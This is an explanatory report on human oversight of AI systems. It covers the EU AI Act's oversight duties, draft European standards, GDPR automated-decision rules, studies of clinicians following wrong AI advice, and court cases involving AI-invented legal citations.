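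Sometimes people can't agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers a selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, although inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. A reviewer could still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistical thresholds. If she lets the selection stand, it is unclear whether she made a mistake, let alone whether the tool caused it.

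A provider can also avoid the duty if an exception in Article 6(3) applies. A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of several conditions. The provider makes this assessment itself. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. People can still rely too much on such a system, but Article 14 would not protect anyone from the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exception.

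More broadly, they propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They say the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to impose such a costly requirement.

### The draft standard on human oversight

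The draft that European standards bodies published a year later, prEN 18229-3:2026, does have a section headed "Testing for automation bias". The draft is intended to support Article 14 as a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested for use with EU legislation. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers can also comply in other ways.

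Older guidance, including AESIA's and VDE's, refers to Part 1 of the same series, which was going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry now lists Part 1 as "Logging", and oversight has moved to Part 3.

The German standards body offers the contents list of Part 3 for free (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) but charges at least €105.20 for the draft itself. The British standards body's page for the draft has a read-and-comment option (BSI, *AI trustworthiness framework*). The headings show what the draft covers but not how demanding its requirements are.

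The draft divides oversight measures into three kinds:

- Retrospective review takes place after the system has produced its output. At the bank, an officer might re-read a selection of last week's refusals.
- Alert-triggered intervention starts when something calls for a person's attention, such as a score close to the cut-off.
- Continuous monitoring means that a person follows the system while it operates, as a control-room operator does.

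None of these three headings plainly describes a human in the loop, which is what many organisations mean by human review, though the draft may well cover it under one of them. The draft also has a separate section on remote biometric identification, with headings on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent.

The draft deals with reaction time before it reaches the three kinds of measure. To prevent harm, an overseer has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. Suppose a fraud detection system blocks card payments within a fifth of a second and an analyst needs two minutes to examine an alert. She cannot prevent a wrongful block, however attentive she is, but she can lift it afterwards. The draft has a heading for such cases, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

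Another heading is "Overload and conflict". If the same analyst receives 40 alerts an hour, she has 80 minutes of work for every 60 minutes on shift. The provider or the bank would have to reduce the number of alerts, add staff, or accept that she can't examine every alert properly.

The draft then covers four functions, which correspond closely to the powers in Article 14(4). In the ordinary sense of the words, an officer disregards the model's output if she ignores it and works from the bank statements, overrides it if she replaces "refuse" with "approve", and reverses it if she withdraws a refusal that has already gone out. A transition to a safe state stops the system without causing new harm, for example by sending applications to staff instead of refusing them automatically.

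The section on automation bias has two headings, one on awareness and one on testing. Readers cannot tell from the headings who takes the test, how many wrong outputs it includes or what counts as passing. Who takes it is especially important because, according to BSI, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If the software firm tests a few rested volunteers in its own office, the result may be a poor guide to how the bank's officers perform at the end of a long day. This would repeat the Act's problem of giving the provider a duty about something that happens at the deployer.

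The public enquiry on the draft was due to close on 7 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, the two bodies can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for Part 3, weaknesses that commenters have identified could remain in the first edition.

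### Quality management and international guidance

Providers of high-risk systems also need a quality management system. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to be harmonised under the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore won't give a provider the presumption of conformity. EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft) is the candidate standard for that purpose.

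The draft failed its first enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Too few national members supported it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June and expect the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal later in 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) still lists the standard as not harmonised.

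In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, quality means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. This is the main difference from ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A software firm that uses EN 18286 has to manage Article 14 as a legal requirement. CEN-CENELEC says the standard addresses human oversight, but the draft's contents list has no heading for it, so the detail will presumably come from prEN 18229-3. The standard is for providers, so a bank that only uses a model is outside its scope.

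ISO/IEC also has a project devoted to oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The November 2025 edition is a draft, and the German enquiry on it closed on 16 February 2026. According to the scope statement of an earlier draft, it covers human control and monitoring of AI systems by all types of organisation throughout the system's life cycle, and extends an existing technical specification on the controllability of AI. Deployers could therefore use it as well as providers, but as its title indicates, it gives only guidance.

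### Did a person make the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018 and is not limited to AI. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

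Organisations often try to stay outside Article 22 by having a person approve the result. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose automated scores lenders used to decide on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that Article 22 can apply when the final decision depended decisively on the score, even if a person at the lender had both the formal and the practical power to decide otherwise.

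If officers at the boat repairer's bank almost always refuse applicants with a low score, the score may be the real decision, even though an officer signed her refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

A high agreement rate alone should not be enough to show this, but the bank would have a better case if its officers recorded their own assessment before seeing the score. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that without such records, it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made the decision.

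Article 22 also does not test whether reviewers catch errors. If an officer thinks carefully about each file but misses most of the model's mistakes, she has still made the decisions herself. Data protection law can expose a reviewer who merely signs off, but the applicant also needs a reviewer who notices that her income is seasonal.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules allow significant automated decisions more widely than before, but restrict those that use sensitive data, such as health data. When a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

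The Act gives no numerical definition of "meaningful". The UK regulator's audit toolkit, the ICO's *Human review*, notes that the Act's data protection provisions are in force but still refers to the old Article 22. The ICO expects reviewers to have suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge decisions. Organisations should log each override with the reasons for it. They should also set target accuracy rates and tolerances, but these apply to the AI system's outputs, not to how well reviewers catch errors. The closest thing to a test of the reviewers is "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, and the ICO lists this only as an option.

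The ICO also considers how reviewers could make the system worse. If their corrections feed back into the model, one careless reviewer could introduce new errors. The ICO therefore expects organisations to have a way to re-review or overturn a reviewer's decisions.

The EDPS, which oversees data processing by EU institutions, gives the most demanding definition, in a paper that it says is not a legal interpretation. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Oversight by an officer who works conscientiously but never improves a decision would not meet this definition, although it might keep the bank outside Article 22.

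The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. Without the last condition, a loan officer with the time, knowledge and authority to correct a refusal may still let it stand because the bank rewards her for closing files quickly.

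The EDPS says organisations should treat a system as if it were deciding on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and should design the oversight accordingly. It also recommends regular external audits of how far people depend on the system. Unlike AESIA, it approves of planting test items in live work. Its example is airport security, where software adds fictional threats to X-ray images and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them.

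The table sets out what each instrument asks for. ISO/IEC 42001 is included for comparison.

| Instrument | Who does what | Does it bind? | Does it ask for measured reviewer performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider makes effective oversight possible and enables awareness of automation bias | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly; Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the measures must work |
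| AI Act, Article 14(5) | The deployer has two people separately confirm a remote biometric match before acting on it | Yes, from December 2027, with exceptions | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer assigns competent, trained people and gives them authority and support | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Mainly the provider designs and documents oversight measures | No; it is a draft, and use of the final standard will be voluntary | It covers testing for automation bias; the public headings show no pass mark |
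| EN 18286 | The provider runs a quality management system for the Act | No; its use is voluntary | The draft's headings mention no such measure |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Organisations of any type can follow its advice on oversight | No; it is draft guidance | Its public scope statement mentions no such measure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation monitors the controls it has chosen | Only on organisations that adopt it | Only if the organisation's own planned results include it |
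| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation does not leave significant decisions solely to automation, unless an exception applies | Yes, already | No; it concerns whether a person decided |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation ensures meaningful human involvement or follows the rules for automated decisions | Yes, already | No |
| AESIA guidance | The provider supplies a forced error mode and the deployer tests its staff with it | No | Yes, but without a pass mark |
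| ICO toolkit | The organisation logs overrides, limits caseloads and sets accuracy targets for the AI system | No; it explains the regulator's expectations | Only as an option, through mystery shopping |
| EDPS paper | Providers and deployers create the conditions for effective oversight and have it audited | No | Yes, through audits and test items, but without a pass mark |

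## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

There is no single rate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when advice presented as AI-generated was right, but only 20 to 46 per cent when it was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave up a correct judgment for a wrong AI prediction in about 7 per cent of their assessments. These figures can't be compared directly because they use different denominators and comparisons. In both experiments, the AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

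### Forty-four physicians and a chatbot

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

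For every case, the researchers offered a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The doctors could consult or ignore it, and also use their usual reference sources. Half of them got unaltered recommendations, while the rest got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor, according to MedPath's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, NEJM Clinician reports.

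Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. They graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, a raw difference of 11.6 percentage points. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

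The raw figure is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The adjusted figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for other influences on the scores, which in a trial like this typically include case difficulty and differences between doctors. With only 22 people in each group, one group can easily end up with stronger doctors by chance, or with more of the easier cases if some people run out of time. The gap widened after adjustment, so the group given flawed advice probably had some such advantage, which hid part of the effect.

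The researchers also scored the diagnosis each doctor considered most likely. Accuracy was 90.5 per cent with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 points.

These averages seem to cover all six cases, but only three contained wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the flawed cases would be about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. It would be larger among doctors who read the wrong recommendations, since about three in ten did not consult ChatGPT.

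The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), which the researchers filed before the trial, gave the best top diagnosis two points, the same as one fully correct supporting finding. In the MedPath entry, the best top diagnosis earns 18 points and a finding earns one, so a doctor who copies a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT loses many more points. The separate result for the top diagnosis does not depend on this weighting and shows a gap in the same direction.

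The plan was to recruit 25 doctors per group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points. The trial's protocol lists an enrolment of 50, but the results cover only 44. That gap matters in a trial this small, though even the low end of the confidence interval is well above zero.

### Nobody worked without AI

The researchers assigned the doctors to the groups at random, so the planted errors are the best explanation for the gap. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

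The difference in scores between doctors given wrong ChatGPT recommendations and those given correct ones reflects both the harm from following bad advice and the loss of good advice. A doctor who notices that a recommendation is wrong, discards it and works out the case herself has fully resisted automation bias. She will still tend to score lower than a doctor who received the right answer, because she had less help.

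The benefit of working with a language model could be large. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a separate trial in Pakistan, in which 60 physicians were randomly assigned to work with or without a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4 per cent and those without it 42.6 per cent.

If the doctors with planted errors in Qazi's trial matched the other group on the three sound cases, they must have averaged about 62 per cent on the flawed ones, well above the 42.6 per cent in the other trial. The two trials had different participants and may have differed in their cases and scoring, so subtracting one result from the other would be wrong. Still, the comparison leaves open the possibility that losing good advice explains much of the gap. Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors lowered performance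 "by inducing automation bias", but their design cannot establish this. A count of the doctors who gave the planted diagnosis as their own would be more direct evidence.

The separate trial suggests that doctors can also overlook or reject correct advice. The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had access to it.

Wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent, below their baseline without AI. When the researchers added explanations of the predictions, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

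The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy below baseline, while correct ones reportedly raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can grow tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less. These two studies are better evidence than the Lahore trial that bad advice itself does harm.

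### Pathologists and the 25 per cent line

The 28 participants in the pathology experiment estimated the tumour percentages alone two weeks before they used the AI, which gave each person a baseline. Twenty-five were pathologists, two were residents and one was a non-physician member of a pathology team. The AI was a working system, and its errors were real. The researchers had trained it on one set of breast cancer images and also used it on images from other sources, including colorectal cancer. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

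Rosbach and colleagues separated automation bias from anchoring, the pull of a number on a person's judgment. They counted a case as automation bias if a pathologist's correct first estimate of the proportion of tumour cells became incorrect after a wrong AI prediction. They treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires about that proportion. If a pathologist overestimates a sample below that threshold, the genetic test can come back falsely negative and misdirect the patient's treatment.

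Anchoring can shift a clinician's estimate without making it wrong. Suppose a sample contains 20 per cent tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 18, and the AI predicts 40. If she then raises her estimate to 23, the AI has influenced her, but she is still on the correct side of the cutoff between a right and a wrong judgment. Raising it to 28 would put her on the wrong side.

In 560 estimates made with AI, the pathologists switched to agree with the AI 67 times. They were right to switch 29 times and wrong 38 times. The reported 7 per cent is the 38 wrong switches divided by all 560 estimates. As in the earlier loan officer example, the share would have been higher if the researchers had divided only by the cases in which the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong.

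Judged against the 25 per cent line, nine more switches went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Yet the pathologists' average error fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. This can happen because an estimate can move closer to the true value but cross to the wrong side of the line. If the true value is 24 per cent, changing an estimate from 10 to 27 per cent cuts the error from 14 points to three but puts the sample in the wrong category.

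Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same person may well give a different number two weeks later. No group did the task twice without AI, so there is no way to tell how many judgments would have changed anyway.

The anchoring result rests on more data because it uses the size of every estimate. In the researchers' statistical model, an AI prediction 10 points higher was associated with a final estimate 4.4 points higher, compared with 5.5 points for the same difference in the pathologist's own first estimate. The pathologists gave the AI's predictions almost as much weight as their own first estimates. They gave the AI less weight when its advice was poor, but did not disregard it.

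Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Automation bias was equally common with and without it, with 19 cases out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, answers were an average of 27.8 points from the true value with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That difference could be chance, because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely in both.

There is better evidence that time pressure strengthened anchoring. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), average reliance rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one, a statistically significant increase. Rosbach and colleagues caution that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not a countdown, so a pathologist near the end of a long list might behave differently.

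### Mammograms with invented advice

The mammography experiment is older, but reviews still tend to quote its figures. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers prepared a suggested category for each image themselves, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product.

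The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among the 11 moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the five very experienced ones, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

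Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at BI-RADS ratings at a median of two. Given those ratings, following the system's suggestion was sensible, and the mistake was in how they judged the system.

Like the Lahore trial, this study compared accuracy with correct advice to accuracy with wrong advice. The 80 per cent accuracy with correct suggestions includes any help they gave, so the readers' unaided accuracy was probably between the two figures. The 60-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much AI advice reduced inexperienced radiologists' accuracy. A wrong BI-RADS category is also not necessarily a wrong diagnosis, and some category errors have much greater consequences for the patient than others.

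### Later radiology studies

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of scans of the brain's blood vessels, avoided the problem of a missing baseline by having nine readers examine 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as a suspected aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall.

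Inexperienced readers rated these false-alarm cases as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only seven times with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced readers' results are fairly clear evidence that the false alarms themselves misled them. However, with 30 ratings per group, each group probably had just three readers, so the result for the very experienced readers is weak evidence about very experienced radiologists in general.

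Even without AI, all three groups found something suspicious in more than a third of these cases. The images were difficult, which would have made a false alarm easier to believe.

In a 2026 study of breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 119 of the AI's 265 false alarms, or 45 per cent. They corrected 63 per cent of those for benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits), 46 per cent for benign microcalcifications (fine ones) and 21 per cent for benign masses.

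Readers may have let the other 146 stand for reasons other than automation bias. A second reader may have found the same spot suspicious without any prompting, and caution is reasonable in a group with more cancers than an ordinary screening group. But correction rates differ enough between kinds of lesion that an overall rate could mislead a hospital, because its reviewers might handle calcium deposits well and masses poorly.

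*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. According to the review, there was no known comparable experiment that gave sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

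### The clinical studies compared

| Study | Participants | Task | Share of wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 AI-trained physicians in two groups | Diagnose six written cases with optional ChatGPT-4o advice | 3 of 6 cases in one group; no planted errors in the other | 73.3% with planted errors, 84.9% without; adjusted difference 14.0 points |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Estimate tumour cell percentage on 20 images, first alone and then with AI | Substantial AI errors on about half of the images | Wrong advice reversed a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments |
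| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | About 80% correct with right advice; 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% with wrong advice, by rising experience |
| Cerebral aneurysm study | 9 readers | Look for aneurysms in 20 cases, with and without AI | Apparently 10 of 20 cases | "Unremarkable" ratings on false-alarm cases fell from 19 to 7 among inexperienced readers, and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones |
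| Double-reading cohort | Second readers in breast screening | Review lesions that the AI had marked | The correction rate covers false alarms only | Second readers corrected 119 of 265 false alarms |

Most of these results concern errors of commission. The mammography experiment comes closest to measuring errors of omission, such as missing a tumour that the AI left unmarked. Some of its wrong suggestions were apparently too low and would have been falsely reassuring, but its main accuracy figures do not separate these from suggestions that were too high. In Skitka's work with students, training affected the two kinds of error differently, so a rate measured for one may not apply to the other.

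### From the experiment to the ward

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites an older study of automated electrocardiogram readings that included effects on treatment. Clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm and prevent blood clots. The quarter appears to be a share of the wrong outputs, unlike the 7 per cent from pathology, and that share is what a hospital needs to know about its reviewers. The rate may not apply to current AI, because the software was much simpler.

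Most of the newer experiments use vignettes or selected images. A vignette gives the doctor a complete, tidy case, whereas in a consultation she has to decide what to ask and examine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, tested AI suggestions that arrived while physicians were still gathering information. The paper notes that most earlier randomised trials used static text or structured tasks, and it also discusses signs of overreliance.

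It is hard to predict which way the artificial setting shifts the results. A doctor may take more care with a real patient than with a paper exercise, but in practice she is also interrupted more often and has no researcher grading her answers.

The share of wrong advice has a more predictable effect, because the number of mistakes reviewers let through is the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the share they fail to correct. In the made-up hospital, the radiologists let through 14 of the chest X-ray assistant's 40 errors in 1,000 images. If the assistant were wrong on 300 images, as often as the supposed AI in the main part of the mammography experiment, they would let through 105 at the same rate. The number of mistakes in an experiment with frequent errors therefore greatly overstates how many a better system would cause.

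A high AI error rate in a study may not exaggerate the share of errors that reviewers fail to correct, and could even understate it. People who see an AI fail on every third case have more reason to be suspicious than a radiologist who has watched it succeed on the last 200 images. Testing this properly takes many cases. If the AI is wrong on 4 per cent of images, a researcher needs 1,000 images to get 40 on which reviewers could follow wrong advice.

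The Lahore trial used ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model, but this probably matters less than it seems to because the researchers planted the errors. A later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same method to test a remedy. A better model would make fewer errors, but doctors would not necessarily be better at spotting the ones that remain.

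### Does expertise protect?

Experience reduces the influence of wrong advice in most of these studies, but not reliably enough to be a safeguard by itself. In the mammography experiment, accuracy was 60 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice for inexperienced readers, 57 points lower for moderately experienced readers and 37 points lower for very experienced readers. Several years of practice therefore made little difference, and the larger benefit among very experienced readers is based on only five people. In the aneurysm study, "unremarkable" ratings fell by 40, 13 and zero points at the corresponding levels of experience, again with very few readers.

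Rosbach and colleagues grouped their pathologists into four bands by experience, from under five years to more than 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, which would put the most experienced band about 0.18 below the least experienced, other things being equal. The study is weak evidence about beginners because only two participants had less than five years of experience, while 15 had more than 15. It also measured reliance on all advice, correct or not. A pathologist who relies less on the AI will resist more of its errors but may also reject more of its correct predictions.

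The Lahore trial adds little on this point. Doctors with provisional registration were eligible, according to its registry entry, so some participants may have been at the very start of their careers. The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of AI training helped, because every participant had it. Even with the training, doctors did worse when given bad advice than when given good advice.

A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that clinicians are protected from wrong advice by knowing the answer, rather than by experience itself. A neuroradiologist who has seen hundreds of harmless vessel variations can quickly dismiss a false alarm about one, but when she covers a colleague's breast clinic, she may depend on the AI as much as a trainee does. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a consistent finding that non-specialists, as well as juniors, agree more often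 with incorrect outputs.

Confidence is an even less dependable sign. Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. Average confidence also rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 with the AI. A reviewer may therefore feel sure of her decision partly because the AI agreed with her.

A senior specialist in the relevant field is the better choice to check a hospital's AI. But even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so a job title and 15 years of practice can't replace testing the reviewer on cases where the AI has erred.

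## What happens in courts, public offices and other professional work?

Lawyers, judges and consultants have put their names to documents containing cases or quotations that an AI system apparently invented. In a large experiment, teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less when they believed an AI had given it. But professionals do not always defer to machines. Judges in Kentucky often went against a risk-scoring tool, and Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's.

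This evidence comes from incidents and experiments. An incident, such as a court filing that cites a non-existent case, shows that an error got past everyone who should have caught it, but not how often this happens, because nobody records the errors that reviewers corrected or that everyone missed. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and decide who sees it, so they can measure its effect. But, as in the clinical experiments, participants may behave differently at work.

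### Invented citations

A language model asked for legal authorities can invent a court decision, including its case name, reference number and a quotation. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations. They became widely known in 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in Mata v. Avianca for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

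The best current count of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a public database of the decisions. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In the UK, a barrister's separate tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases a month earlier, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

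Most of the 2,334 cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's October file and found 1,492 US entries, 885 involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. It flagged a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, also includes decisions that ended in a warning, and a few in which nobody confirmed that AI caused the errors.

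However, the database can include only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Nobody knows how many others went unchallenged, or how many AI-assisted filings were sound, so the count does not give an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Case numbers seem to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert wrote. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. These figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if the quarters go by decision date. But the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). More than 200 older cases would then have been added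 late, and the recent quarters could grow in the same way.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, lawyers are receiving fewer invented cases, and the decline is weak evidence that they check more carefully.

### Three reviews and fourteen invented cases

In the trademark case Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer reviewed a brief several times without checking it.

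In June 2025, a defendant's lawyer asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a case. His brief cited 60 decisions, but 14 did not exist and others did not contain the quotations he attributed to them. Judge Failla ordered him to explain. His reply included another false citation, and the court warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. While the judge was considering whether to punish him, he filed another brief that cited another non-existent case.

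He testified under oath that August, saying he had found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never personally checked the citations.

In February 2026, the judge found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the money went to lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, and that the judge noted he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect it directly.

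An office log could truthfully have recorded three completed reviews of this brief, yet no review established whether the cases existed. The lawyer could have found out by looking them up in a legal database. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this the weak form of automation bias, because the contrary evidence was available to him and he never consulted it.

### Why the duty to verify did not prevent it

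American lawyers already have a strict duty to check their citations. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its legal arguments. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes Mercante v. Tarzia, an October 2026 decision in which Judge Margo Brodie held that this duty requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. The lawyer had used an AI tool to find cases and cited them without checking them. Brodie found a violation but imposed no sanction, because Rule 11 leaves sanctions to the court's discretion and limits them to what will deter a repeat.

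A lawyer's duty to check the cases she cites takes effect when she signs the filing, and normally nobody asks for proof that she has read them. The first people to check may be the opposing lawyers, who have a strong reason to look for mistakes. A missing check is therefore usually discovered only after the filing has reached the court.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases involving lawyers or paralegals, drawn from Charlotin's database in October 2025. Of the 129 law firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and 39.5 per cent had between two and 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads, misplaced trust in colleagues' drafts and personal troubles that compete with work. AI tools appear to offer relief from these pressures, and many of the lawyers did not understand that the tools could be wrong.

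Her figures do not prove that small firms are more careless. Small firms make up a large part of the American legal profession, so they would dominate the list even if every lawyer ran the same risk. The right comparison would be between their share of the list and their share of AI-assisted filings, but nobody has the second number. Her list also included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

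Warnings have had limited success. The American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024, and Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of cases entered the database afterwards. Five lawyers in her sample appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days. The Flycatcher lawyer repeated his mistake after a judge had warned him personally. Ignorance of the risk can explain a first offence, but these lawyers needed a safeguard that would stop unchecked briefs from being filed.

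A policy that bans only ChatGPT would not be enough either. Charlotin's database includes lawyers who filed invented cases after using CoCounsel and LexisNexis products, which are sold specifically for legal work.

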